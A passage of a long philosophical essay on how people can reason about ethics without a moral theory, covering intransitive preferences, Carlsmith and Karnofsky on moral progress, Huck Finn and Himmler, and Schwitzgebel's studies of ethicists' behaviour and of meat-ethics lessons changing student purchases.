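| Second lottery | orange | grapes |

Suppose someone must choose between two lotteries decided by the same coin flip. The first gives her an apple on heads and a pear on tails, and the second gives her an orange on heads and grapes on tails. If the coin lands heads, she would rather have the apple than the orange, and if it lands tails, she would rather have the pear than the grapes. The first lottery is better for her however the coin lands, so she should choose it.

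If the two prizes in the second lottery are swapped, so that heads gives her grapes and tails gives her an orange, she still has an even chance of each, so the swap shouldn't matter to her. But she prefers grapes to an apple and an orange to a pear, so the second lottery is now better however the coin lands. Her odd preferences have therefore led to a contradiction, because she should choose the first lottery over the second and also the second over the first.

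The argument relies on a principle with two parts. First, if one lottery gives you something better however the coin lands, you should prefer it. Second, when two results are equally likely, it doesn't matter which prize goes with which result. Carlsmith originally wrote that one lottery is better than another if, for each prize in the other, it gives something better with at least the same probability. He later added a note that he had got the principle wrong.

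The problem with Carlsmith's original wording is that it can favour a lottery that usually pays nothing over one that always pays something. Suppose one lottery has ten equally likely prizes, from £1 to £10, and another has a one-in-ten chance of paying £11 and otherwise pays nothing. For each prize in the first lottery, the second gives a one-in-ten chance of something better, so the original wording favours the second.

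Stochastic dominance, the usual principle in decision theory, doesn't help with the fruit either. As *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) defines it, one lottery dominates another if, for every prize, it is at least as likely to give something at least as good as that prize, and for some prize it is more likely to. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) calls the principle very plausible and widely accepted. Suppose Ana has no view about how apples compare with pears, or oranges with grapes. Each lottery then gives her a 50% chance of something at least as good as an apple, and the same holds for the other three fruits, so neither dominates. In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell argues that the usual formula is wrong when the values of outcomes aren't ordered like numbers. Comparing the prizes separately for heads and for tails avoids the problem.

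Ana could avoid the contradiction by holding that it matters which side of the coin carries which prize. Perhaps she hates to see what she has missed. When heads comes up and she gets an apple, she minds more if the other lottery would have given her grapes than if it would have given her an orange. This feeling is familiar, but it leads to further oddities.

Suppose she prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples, and the roll of a die decides her prize:

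| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | apple | orange | pear |
| Second lottery | orange | pear | apple |
| Third lottery | pear | apple | orange |

All three lotteries give her a one-in-three chance of each fruit. But on every roll she prefers the first lottery's prize to the second's, the second's to the third's, and the third's to the first's. She would pay to swap one lottery for another with the same chances, and then keep paying to swap again. Gustafsson uses a table like this to build a new money pump.

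Carlsmith expects many such problems for anyone who applies intransitive preferences to everything she does, instead of patching each case as it comes up. But he doubts that they would persuade a determined shrugger, who can simply pick either of the two fruit lotteries. She can't, however, explain her choice by saying that she always takes what she prefers.

### Whether consistency outranks other feelings

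Some anti-realists say that they just care about being consistent. Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares, who finds that he cares more about people close to him, disapproves of favoring anyone because of a coincidence of time and space, and wants to resolve such inconsistencies when he notices them. Carlsmith finds this reason too weak. If consistency is just something Soares likes, as other people like collecting stamps, he has to weigh it against everything else he likes. He may well want his preferences to be transitive, but it would be strange to want that more than he wants to keep utopia.

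Participants in a LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether consistency has a special status among moral views. One observed that most people would say their moral views ought to be consistent, but they would also say that it is wrong to torture their families, and they wouldn't call this less important. Ordinary moral feeling therefore doesn't give consistency a special status. One could answer that people would value consistency more if they thought for longer, but this assumes that the views people reach after longer thought should take priority, which is also in dispute.

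Another participant replied that preferences with no consistency at all would be meaningless, and that anyone who cares about some things has reason to care about what they imply. But they recommended taking only the steps towards consistency that one endorses, starting with the safest, such as getting enough sleep. They also thought it wise to reject clever arguments with horrifying conclusions.

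Both seem right, because they are about different demands. Ana can't put her family's safety ahead of avoiding a contradiction, since no possible action would protect her family by being contradictory. But she can put their safety ahead of transitivity or treating similar cases alike. She will then have to accept some odd choices between lotteries, or have no answer when the man who walks past ponds asks her what the difference is.

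### Theorists have the same trouble

People who look for a complete moral theory can't avoid these clashes either. Since the 1980s they have looked for a way to rank populations that avoids Parfit's conclusion without implying something just as bad, and several have proved that no ranking can do this and also meet some modest conditions. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, for example, showed that any ranking based on people's welfare that meets his conditions implies at least one of three things. An enormous population of barely worthwhile lives can be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Adding a few miserable people is sometimes better than adding many who are mildly happy. Or, for the same number of people, a less equal distribution with lower average welfare is sometimes better than a more equal one with a higher average.

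This counts against Alexander's hope that somebody will find rules that satisfy his intuitions. His optimism puzzles Carlsmith, since Alexander knows of such proofs. But it also takes away much of the theorist's advantage. *Book Review* quotes MacAskill on a public statement in which he and twenty-eight other philosophers said that implying the Repugnant Conclusion shouldn't be a decisive reason to reject a theory. Some of Carlsmith's realist friends accept the conclusion but dislike it intensely. They say that they would choose utopia if they were free to, but that morality unfortunately requires the lizards.

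The theorems rule out some combinations of views, but they don't establish which view to give up. Theorists generally decide by asking which of the remaining conclusions seems least bad. That takes ordinary judgement, much like Alexander's when he stays in World A. Unlike him, they have to apply their answer to every other population, including the one a couple would create by having another child.

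## Finding out that ordinary judgement is wrong

A person's judgements can fit together well and still be terrible. John Newton, who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the 1750s. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. He felt horror at it only later in life, once abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

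A slaveholder in Georgia in 1840 could decide things the way Ana does. He wants his family to prosper and his neighbours to respect him. He bears his slaves no malice, so a filter for antisocial preferences removes nothing. His rule against being terrible stops him from whipping people in a temper, which is roughly what his neighbours mean by "terrible". When a slave runs away, he compares the case with others he is sure about, and it looks to him like theft. His preferences don't run in a circle either, so none of these checks leads him to find a fault in his judgement.

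In his first essay, Carlsmith briefly mentions the objection that slaveholders could have defended doing whatever seems intuitive. Ana can't answer it by pointing to the afternoon of the tablets, because slaveholders also judged some situations well.

Slaves presumably criticised slavery all along, and Spartacus led tens of thousands of them in a revolt against Rome. The historian Robert Fogel's remark that slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years", quoted in the Sentience Institute's history of the British antislavery movement, fits only what respectable people said to one another. Someone on every plantation could have told the slaveholder what was wrong, but the way he made decisions gave him no reason to ask.

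### What the slaveholder got wrong

A moral realist can say that he missed a fact. But the objection favours moral theory only if a theory could have shown him the fact. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* explains how it might. Suppose we believe that five kinds of act are wrong, such as injuring people and breaking promises. If each is wrong for a separate reason, each could have turned out either way. That makes 32 possible patterns, only one of which matches our beliefs. Now suppose that a single feature makes acts wrong, such as causing suffering, and that there are four candidates for this feature, so only four patterns are possible. If one of them matches our beliefs, those beliefs are eight times as likely given a single feature as given separate reasons (1/4 against 1/32). Someone who began by thinking separate reasons three times as likely should now favour the single feature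 by eight to three. She can then overrule a judgement that doesn't fit it, as a scientist may discard a stray reading.

The calculation treats all 32 patterns as equally likely, which a believer in several duties, such as Ross, would deny. It also helps the slaveholder less than it helps us. Zhao says that how far a simple theory should overrule our judgements depends partly on how confident we are in them, and the slaveholder is as sure that he may own people as that he must keep his promises. The principle "don't make white people suffer" also fits his judgements better than "don't make people suffer". He can use a theory to correct a few bad judgements among many good ones, but only if he suspects the bad ones.

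If anti-realism is true, there is no moral fact that the slaveholder fails to see, and Zhao thinks an anti-realist may also have no good reason to let a simple theory overrule her judgements. Carlsmith, who is an anti-realist, concedes that anti-realists have not yet explained what it means for a policy to be wrong. If the right answer is whatever a person would accept after long reflection, as some say, then nothing outside the reflection can correct it. Maximising bricks would be right for someone whose reflection ended there, and keeping slaves would be right for a slaveholder who still accepted it after years of reflection.

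Ana can still say that the slaveholder ruined the lives of the people he owned, even if she can't show that he failed by his own standards. But the objection also applies to her, whatever she thinks about moral truth. She cares about other people, and she may be doing something today that she would stop at once if she saw it clearly. Like the slaveholder, she might not feel any doubt about it.

### Carlsmith on seeing more whole

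Carlsmith answers in his second essay, *Seeing more whole*. He concedes that talking about what a person happens to care about is not enough when that person is faced with a concentration camp, and he leaves open whether an extra realm of moral facts would be enough either. He argues that people who refuse to think systematically lose track of what they are doing. Systematic thought can show them which policies are possible, which one they are following, and what they might choose to be.

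The first benefit Carlsmith describes is learning from Parfit's worlds that nobody can keep every judgement that looks right on its own. He thinks this matters even to someone who will never have to choose between the worlds, because she may otherwise mock people who worry about future generations, believing that her own view has no awkward consequences.

Carlsmith illustrates the second benefit with a man who writes that all men are created equal and believes he treats them that way, but who owns slaves, some of whom are men. Logic can show him that his belief about himself is false. Carlsmith admits that this doesn't yet require him to free anyone, since he could cross out the sentence instead. But he would then have to own slaves without his flattering view of himself, which some people would find hard.

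Carlsmith has friends who used to be utilitarians and now say that ethics is "a big mess". He likes that they take more of their feelings into account, but he thinks they have lost some self-knowledge. If asked whether his view implied something dreadful, a total utilitarian would say yes. Someone who promises only to be sensible and not to follow arguments to extreme conclusions hasn't said what she favours, and Carlsmith observes that politicians are vague for a reason. Some group or process with power also put common sense into people's heads, along with their sense of which conclusions are too extreme. He thinks common sense is often wise, and that its survival is some evidence of this, but a person can't tell whether she agrees with it until she sees what it supports.

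This is a fair complaint, but a stated theory can also hide things. Carlsmith notes that a utilitarian promotes total happiness only if he is good at putting the theory into practice. A person who wants to know what she has been favouring could look at what she did last year. A list of whom she phoned back and whom she kept waiting would help Ana more than a theory would.

### The dog and the pig

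Carlsmith's main example of the third benefit, choosing what to be, begins with you eating pork chops at dinner. A friend tells you about a man who keeps his dog in a metal crate where it can't roll over. He beats it, and in a few years he will slit its throat and eat it, which is legal where he lives. You are horrified. Then you remember that farms in your own country keep pigs in much the same way, and that a pig is probably about as conscious as a dog.

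If the pig horrifies you too, you have learned something about what you care about. If you feel nothing, you could carry on eating, or you could try to explain the difference. Soft fur doesn't explain it, because you also feel for a hippo in a crate. After more tests like this, the best explanation turns out to be that your culture taught you to feel for some animals and not others, for reasons to do with farming, zoos and cuteness.

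A realist would call this a bias, because the process that shaped your feelings wasn't sensitive to moral facts. Carlsmith thinks anti-realists are too quick to call it a bias too. Everything we care about has a cause, including your concern for the dog. Still, you can learn from the explanation what you have been supporting. In a country that kept dogs in crates, you would have gone along with it, and you may wonder what you would have done in a country that kept some people in crates.

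He then suggests that you look again, perhaps by sitting on the concrete next to the pig, and decide what to do. If you put down the chop because the pig suffers, its suffering moved something in you, however cold you felt, and Carlsmith thinks we can rightly call this care. On his view, what people value consists partly in what they choose, so they don't have to wait for their feelings to change first.

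The same freedom allows a diner to look carefully at the pig and still eat it. Carlsmith gives the slaveholder a way to find out what he is, but the slaveholder may not mind what he finds. Carlsmith also doesn't treat self-examination as a supreme value, since he says that it competes with jogging for a person's time. Self-examination helps most with people who would mind if they saw what they were doing, and Ana seems to be one of them.

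### Future-proof ethics

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wants a "future-proof" ethics, one whose decisions would look better than conventional ones after much more moral progress. Custom and intuition once led people to see wife-beating as a duty and homosexuality as a hanging offence, and he expects our descendants to be appalled by something we do today.

His candidate combines three ideas:

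- People should derive their verdicts from a few principles, because they can examine a few principles for prejudice more thoroughly than they can examine every separate intuition.
- Any two benefits should have a fixed exchange rate. If saving one life is worth as much as sparing ten billion people a speck of dust in the eye, then sparing eleven billion people is worth more than the life.
- Anyone who can feel pleasure or suffering counts, including farm animals and perhaps some computer programs.

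Karnofsky calls the second idea thin utilitarianism and the third sentientism. He doesn't fully endorse the combination, but he uses it for questions such as where to give money. He keeps his ordinary rules against deceiving people and breaking his word. One critic asked where those rules came from, if not from the intuitions he distrusts.

Other critics doubted that the future deserves so much respect. If morals drift without improving, people will still think they see progress in the past, because recent generations agree with them more than distant ones did. A man from 1400 who saw our sexual customs would conclude that he should avoid becoming like us. One defender of Karnofsky replied that later generations know more. For example, they no longer believe in witches, and they know how Nazism turned out. This is a good reason to trust changes that came from learning facts. But the defender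 also imagined a future in which artificial wombs are so convenient that parents raise several babies for three months, keep the best one and painlessly kill the others. He thought we should seriously consider whether our horror at this is the mistake, though most people would sooner stop deferring to the future than doubt that horror.

Karnofsky's argument can also be criticised as circular. He recommends his theory because it would have put people ahead of moral progress, but he needs something like it to recognise which changes were progress. He describes past progress as a widening of the circle of those who count. A critic pointed out that the circle has also narrowed, since most of us no longer give weight to ghosts, ancestors or sacred animals. We can reply that ghosts don't exist, but our ancestors did, and they had wishes about what we would do.

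The fixed exchange rates have odd results too. Suppose a man is receiving electric shocks in an accident, and nobody can free him without interrupting a show. If the audience is large enough, their small pleasures outweigh his agony, and under Karnofsky's principle we should leave him there. Later generations might find this harder to forgive than our conventions.

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes avoiding the circularity by judging a moral change by how it came about. If people changed their norms because they had reduced a bias, or had tried another way of living and learned from it, we have some reason to call the change progress, whichever norm they ended up with. People may still disagree about what counts as a bias, since a callous person can regard pity as one. But they can often agree that someone believed a convenient falsehood, or never heard from the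 people he was making decisions about.

### What the abolitionists owed to theory

Karnofsky's favourite evidence is Jeremy Bentham (1747–1832). Bentham called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and an end to laws against homosexual acts. He said the question about animals was whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. These views were rare in his day, and it is impressive that he held them all.

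However, James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge who accepted much the same utilitarian principle as Mill, wrote a book attacking Mill's arguments for liberty and for the rights of women. We may also remember Bentham and Mill partly because their causes won, so a fair test would have to include forgotten utilitarians. Perhaps utilitarianism attracts people who would have been ahead of their time anyway. Karnofsky himself calls the record only suggestive.

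Other systematic thinkers did badly. Koonz notes in *The Nazi Conscience* that many major Enlightenment treatises portrayed Africans, American Indians and women as creatures without reason.

The abolitionists did appeal to general principles, above all the Golden Rule and the equality of humans before God. But Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, thinks that these principles settled little by themselves, because slaveholders could accept them and dispute how they applied. She gives more credit to the people whom slavery affected. After emancipation, freed people took part in experiments with new ways of organising labour in societies such as Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. She argues that they won more freedom this way than the white abolitionists' arguments would have given them.

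Race Traitor's *The Huck Finn Symposium* (1993) recalls that former slaves published their life stories before the Civil War, often with abolitionists' help, and that these books did a great deal to turn northern opinion against slavery. Abolitionists took much of their language from religion, but slavery's defenders quoted the Bible too, and Newton's faith didn't trouble him while he was trading slaves. Since Christians had owned slaves for centuries, their religion alone can't explain why so many of them changed their minds when they did.

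Anderson's critics object that she draws strong conclusions from very little history. They also say that if victims could gain only by resisting together, nobody would have passed laws to protect animals or small children. That seems right, and general arguments probably helped to pass those laws. Slave narratives showed readers what had happened to particular people, and a principle could keep those readers from treating each narrator as an exception.

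### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

When a principle conflicts with a feeling, sometimes the principle is wrong. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) discusses Mark Twain's Huck, who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a runaway slave. As they approach free territory, Huck's conscience torments him over what he sees as helping to steal Jim from Miss Watson, who has never done him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't bring himself to do it and tells them the man is white. All the reasons he can think of support betraying Jim, with only a feeling against it, and he believes he has done wrong out of weakness.

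Huck keeps the slave hunters from taking Jim, whether or not he deserves praise for it. The philosopher James Montmarquet denies that he does, because Huck doesn't believe that he ought to help. Taylor (2012), in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*, rejects this claim.

Bennett's other main case is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS and its concentration camps and followed bad principles despite his sympathy. Himmler told his generals that they had seen a thousand corpses lying together and had still "remained decent fellows". He described the killing as a burden he had to bear. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Bennett takes as signs that he still had human feelings and acted against them. "Don't be terrible" would hardly have stopped him, because his principles required him to overcome his own horror.

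Bennett thinks the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards had an even worse morality. Edwards reasoned that a punishment should be as bad as the crime, and that any offence against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad and so deserves eternal torment. The argument is simple, general and seems consistent. Edwards added that the saints in heaven will rejoice to see the damned suffer, and he doesn't appear to have felt any conflict about this.

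Bennett's remedy is to keep our sympathies sharp and revise our principles under pressure from them, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist. But he doesn't think we should always put sympathy first. He thinks a mother should hand her sick child to the doctor even if the child screams, and that an Allied soldier in the Second World War was right to keep fighting in spite of the ghastly things he saw. Principles also help people through periods when they are too angry or depressed to feel much for anyone. Bennett gives no formula for choosing between sympathy and principle, so we have to rely on ordinary judgement.

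Huck goes further than Bennett and decides to give up on morality. Since he feels bad whether he does right or wrong, he will "do whichever come handiest at the time". This is close to living on preferences and strategies alone. Bennett expects it to turn out well, because Huck's morality was cruel and his sympathies are broad.

In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Steve Clarke (2020) answers by pointing to the end of the novel. Slave hunters have caught Jim, and a family is holding him in a cabin. Huck could easily free him, but Tom Sawyer wants the escape to resemble an adventure story. For three weeks the boys fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, and when it nearly smashes his teeth, Huck remarks that nothing could have worked better. Huck's sympathies were unreliable even earlier, on the raft. When Jim said he would steal his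 children back if necessary, Huck felt sorry for their owner.

Clarke concludes that Huck's sympathies can't reliably check the morality of slavery, because that morality has shaped them. When Jim gives up his chance of freedom to stay with the wounded Tom, Huck decides that Jim must be "white inside". This lets him admire Jim without changing his opinion of other Black people.

A novel can't prove how real minds work, but Clarke also cites Jesse Prinz and Paul Bloom, who argue that empathy tends to follow our prejudices. Clarke argues that Huck failed because he decided to stop thinking about right and wrong. Huck knew that slavery was illegal across the river in Illinois and that abolitionists opposed it. Even without a moral theory, he could have asked one of them why, or watched to see whether other slaves behaved like Jim.

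### Checks without a theory

Suppose Ana's pharmacy also serves outpatients. Those who collect methadone, a drug for treating heroin addiction, have to use a hatch at the back, beside the bins, and wait until the staff have served everyone else. The staff consider this discreet. Ana has never thought about it, and her rough rules give her no reason to, because nobody calls it terrible.

Ana could start by asking the people at the hatch. One man may tell her that he waits forty minutes in the rain and has lost a job because of it. A woman may say that she likes the hatch because her neighbours use the front counter. Ana could hardly have worked out either fact alone. But hearing people helps only if she believes them and cares about what they say. Huck heard Jim say that he wanted his children, and thought less of him for it. Some people have also learned to expect so little that they won't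 complain, and others may have stopped coming. Ana also can't learn anything by asking pigs, babies or people who don't exist yet.

She could also reverse the roles, by standing at the hatch on a wet morning or asking whether she would accept it if she were the one on methadone. This can reveal arrangements that she tolerates only because they fall on somebody else. It works badly when she believes that the other person is a different sort of being. A slaveholder who imagines being a slave imagines somebody who needs a master. It also fails with anyone who would accept the same treatment. Edwards held that no human being deserved to escape hell, so imagining himself among the damned wouldn't have changed his view. Reversing the roles can also lead someone to reject what is right, as when a mother imagines being her frightened child and sends the doctor away.

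Comparing like cases requires less imagination. People who collect insulin also come to the pharmacy regularly, and nobody sends them round to the bins. If there is a good reason for the difference, such as a series of thefts from the front counter, Ana can look for evidence of it. If she finds none, the hatch begins to look like contempt. But the comparison doesn't show which treatment to change. The hospital could send the insulin patients to the bins too, just as the diner could stop worrying about the dog. Ana could also do what Huck did and make an exception for a patient she likes. And if the pharmacy treated everyone badly, the comparison wouldn't reveal it, because there would be no difference to notice.

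Finally, Ana can ask what past critics noticed before most people did. Early opponents of slavery saw that people who profited from it called it natural and necessary, and that hardly anyone had consulted the slaves. Ana can look for the same signs without knowing what makes an act wrong. The hatch suits the staff, and nobody has asked the patients. But she will choose the critics she already agrees with. A century ago, many educated reformers supported eugenics and thought they were ahead of their time, and someone who admired them would have learned to look for different signs. Past critics also help little with a practice that has no precedent.

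All these checks can fail when it doesn't occur to Ana that she affects someone, because she won't think to question, imagine or compare the people involved. A general principle such as Bentham's question about suffering can help, because it prompts her to consider any creature that can suffer, even when custom and feeling don't. She can ask it without believing that total happiness is all that matters. But it wouldn't help her notice wrongs that cause no suffering, such as lying to a patient who never finds out.

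Ana asks the next five people who come to the hatch, but she doesn't hear from the patients who stopped coming. Four of the five would rather use the front counter, and one doesn't want to be seen there, so she persuades her manager to let them choose.

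## Whether people with a moral theory behave better

An ethics professor might have noticed the hatch years before Ana did. Aristotle said that people study ethics to become good, and many who teach it today hope it improves their students. If people who knew moral theories behaved noticeably better than people who didn't, Ana would have a practical reason to want one, whatever she thought about moral truth.

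### What ethics professors say and do

*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) compared ethicists (philosophers who specialise in ethics) with other professors. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent a questionnaire to 980 professors in five American states, and 573 replied, including 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The professors rated various kinds of behaviour from very bad to very good, then described their own. Schwitzgebel and Rust could check some of the answers using state voting records and up to three emails they sent to professors that appeared to come from students.

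| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Think it good to give away a tenth of one's income | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Average share of income given in 2008, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Think it good to vote regularly | 90% | 85% | 89% |
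| Votes per year in state records | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Think it bad not to answer students' emails consistently | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Replies to the three emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call eating meat bad, but the differences in what the groups had eaten for dinner could be due to chance. More ethicists said that they never ate mammals (27% against 13%), but this difference may not be real, because people seem to have understated how much meat they ate. Of those who said they ate it once a week, 21% had eaten it the evening before, when at most 14% would have done so if their answers were accurate.

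The emails are another reason to distrust what professors say about themselves. Of the 122 who claimed to answer every student's email, only 31% answered all three of the invented ones. Some professors later said they may have been thinking only of students whose names they recognised. But the three groups seem to have overstated how reliably they reply by about the same amount, so this affects the comparison between them little.

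The ethicists set a higher standard for charity. Only 9% of them thought the typical professor need not give anything, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups. But they reported giving about as much as professors outside philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Rust also offered half the professors a $10 donation to a charity of their choice if they returned the questionnaire. The offer raised the response rate of the other philosophers from 59% to 67%, but 59% of ethicists replied whether or not they received it. These response rates are weak evidence about generosity, since a professor who gives a lot to charity may still be too busy to answer a survey.

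The researchers gave professors one point for each of seven kinds of good behaviour, including voting, being an organ donor and keeping in touch with one's mother. Ethicists averaged 4.4, other philosophers 4.3 and professors in other fields 4.5. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust found the same lack of difference across the quantitative studies published by then, all led by one or both of them.

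### Knowing the theories and holding one

Many ethicists may not hold a moral theory, even though they know a lot about such theories. Of the philosophers who answered the questionnaire, 29% found virtue ethics most appealing, 23% chose deontology (theories based on duties and rules), and 14% chose consequentialism (which judges acts by their results). Another 4% were sceptics, and 31% had no settled position.

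Respondents behaved much the same whichever of the three theories they chose. Virtue ethicists were the least likely to be organ donors. Consequentialists were no less likely than the others to have eaten meat the night before, although Peter Singer, the best-known critic of meat-eating, is a consequentialist. But this comparison left out the 31% with no settled position, the respondents most like Ana. So the study shows that people who think about theories for a living behave about as well as their colleagues, but not whether people with a theory behave better than people without one.

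Even this result is hard to interpret. Perhaps ethicists rarely apply their work to their own lives, and lecture on famine without considering how much they themselves give. Perhaps reflection improves some of them and gives others better excuses, so that the effects cancel out. Schwitzgebel and Rust also mention the possibility that people with weak moral feelings are drawn to ethics and need the reflection to bring them up to average. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to teach ethics to some people and another subject to similar people, then compare how the two groups behave afterwards.

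### One lesson about meat

For a long time, hardly anyone had tested whether ethics classes change students' behavior. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of donations to student charities. They suggested no overall effect, but four studies are too few to settle much.

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) then reported a larger experiment with 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Cokelet and Singer expected the lesson to change what students ate, but Schwitzgebel, after years of studying ethicists, expected it to change only what they said.

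One group of students read a ten-page article against eating meat by the philosopher James Rachels, discussed it for fifty minutes and could watch a film that included footage from factory farms. The other group had a similar lesson about giving to charity. The researchers later obtained receipts for 495 students who had paid for food on campus with their student cards, and focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out most drinks and small snacks. Before the lessons, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

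Students therefore gave up roughly one meat purchase in eight. Hardly any became vegetarians, and the researchers found only one student whose receipts clearly showed meat purchases before the lesson and none after it. Opinions also changed, with 43% of the students who had studied meat agreeing that eating factory-farmed animals was unethical, compared with 29% of the others.

Another part of the experiment found no effect. All the students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with a new vegan menu, and about 10% of each group used it to buy a vegetarian meal. But students used only a third of the vouchers, so this test could easily have missed a small effect. The receipts have weaknesses too, because the researchers could only partly randomize which lesson students received, and some students may have replaced a burger with crisps and a milkshake. The psychologist Nina Strohminger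 told Scientific American that she wanted the effect to be real but couldn't rule out some unknown cause.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) found the effect again two years later in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. They gave the meat lesson to all 730 students in the courses and compared their purchases with those of students who weren't taking the courses. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of everything the first group bought, and from 51% to 42% of their larger purchases, while the comparison group's purchases hardly changed. The researchers had published their main tests in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results. But they got receipts from only 113 of the students, not the 240 or so they had hoped for, which was too few to measure a small change precisely.

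They also describe an experiment by Andrew Jalil and two colleagues, who taught economics students about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Among 215 students, those who had the lesson reduced the share of lunches and dinners in which they bought meat from about 58% to about 54%. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that the students slowly returned to roughly their old habits by the end of the year, but The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* reports that the change remained statistically significant all year.

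### What changed their lunches

Nobody acquires a moral theory in fifty minutes. Rachels argues that meat production makes animals suffer enormously and that our enjoyment of the taste isn't a good enough reason for it. A utilitarian, a Kantian or someone like Ana, who simply minds when animals suffer, can accept this. The argument relies on a general claim, that one shouldn't cause great suffering for a small pleasure, but that claim is far from a set of principles for every case. If the argument changed what students ate, that is evidence for listening to arguments about particular practices, which Ana can already do.

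However, the argument may have had little effect. According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected after the first experiment that other people had influenced the students most, the film second and reasoning least, while his co-authors thought reasoning might have had more influence. All the teachers who led the first meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so.

The second experiment could test some of this, because most of its teachers ate meat and only half the classes saw the film. Meat purchases fell from 28% to 23% among students whose teachers weren't vegetarians, and from 30% to 23% among those whose teachers were, so the students weren't just copying a vegetarian teacher. The film's effect is less clear. Purchases fell from 30% to 21% in classes that saw it and from 30% to 25% in classes that didn't, though the second drop was barely statistically significant.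 For larger purchases, the researchers detected no effect in classes that didn't see the film. But students who only read and talked changed their opinions at least as much as those who watched it.

Students probably influenced one another. At the end of each discussion, the teacher left the room and students could anonymously promise to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. About 39% promised, but the share ranged from 5% to 79% across classes. In one class, a student stood up and announced the promise before the teacher had left, and others seemed to follow.

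It also isn't clear that students ate less meat because they had become convinced it was wrong. After the lesson in the second experiment, students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical still bought meat in 20% of their purchases, compared with 26% for those who didn't. The charity lesson in the first experiment may have backfired. Students who had read Singer's argument against spending money on luxuries were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid such spending. Perhaps his article made them realise how much he was asking them to give up.

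A career in ethics doesn't change what professors eat, even though a single lesson can change what students eat. One possible explanation is that professors have already made whatever changes philosophy was going to inspire, perhaps when they were students. Another is that people adjust their behaviour to those around them. A student's idea of what is normal can change when the whole class is discussing whether to eat animals, while an ethicist keeps having lunch with the same colleagues.

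### Reasons that come after the verdict

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's more general explanation is that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick feeling and then look for reasons to support them. In his best-known example, a brother and sister secretly have sex once, use contraception and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that this was wrong. They mention the risk of birth defects or emotional damage, and when an interviewer points out that the story rules out both, many look for another reason or say that they just know it's wrong. Critics reply that people may not believe the pair came to no harm, in which case those who mention harm are giving their real reason.

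Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion*, treat their findings about professors as a challenge to the view of moral reasoning that Haidt calls the rationalist delusion. One result from their survey fits Haidt's position well. Ethicists voted no more often than other professors, but the ethicists who voted more also thought better of voting. The correlation between how often people voted and how highly they rated voting, which would be 0 if the two were unrelated and 1 if they matched perfectly, was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for the rest. The simplest explanation is that ethicists adjust their opinions to suit their habits.

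But charity shows the opposite pattern. The correlation between how much people thought a professor should give and how much they said they gave was 0.33 for ethicists and 0.62 for professors outside philosophy. Across all the topics, ethicists matched their opinions to their behaviour about as well as everyone else did. Some ethicists may rationalise, but the survey doesn't show that they do it more than other people.

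Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2012) found clearer evidence that people's moral verdicts can shape their theories. They gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral puzzles in different orders, including versions of the runaway trolley. People tend to be harsher on a driver who steers the trolley towards someone if they have first considered pushing a man into its path. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected others, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. They were apparently choosing principles to fit verdicts they would not have given if the puzzles had come in a different order.

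This should worry anyone who trusts a theory because it agrees with her judgements. Ana has no reason to feel superior, because her judgements presumably depend on order too, and she has no principle that might help her notice. She can at least consider her cases in a different order and see whether she still thinks the same. Haidt's view doesn't fit the students easily either, because something in the class influenced their lunches before they chose them, even if it wasn't the argument.

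### Excuses a reasonable person might accept

People also look for reasons before they act, so that they can do what they want and still feel decent about it. The economist Christine Exley (2016) asked people to choose between money for themselves and donations to a charity, some certain and some depending on chance. When the donation was risky, people valued it less because of the risk and kept the money. They were happy to gamble when their own payment was risky, so their choices did not reflect a single attitude to risk.

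*A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020) offers an economic model of this behaviour. A person knows what she really prefers, and also has in mind the various preferences she thinks a good and reasonable person might have. She considers only the options that at least one such person would choose, and picks the one she likes best.

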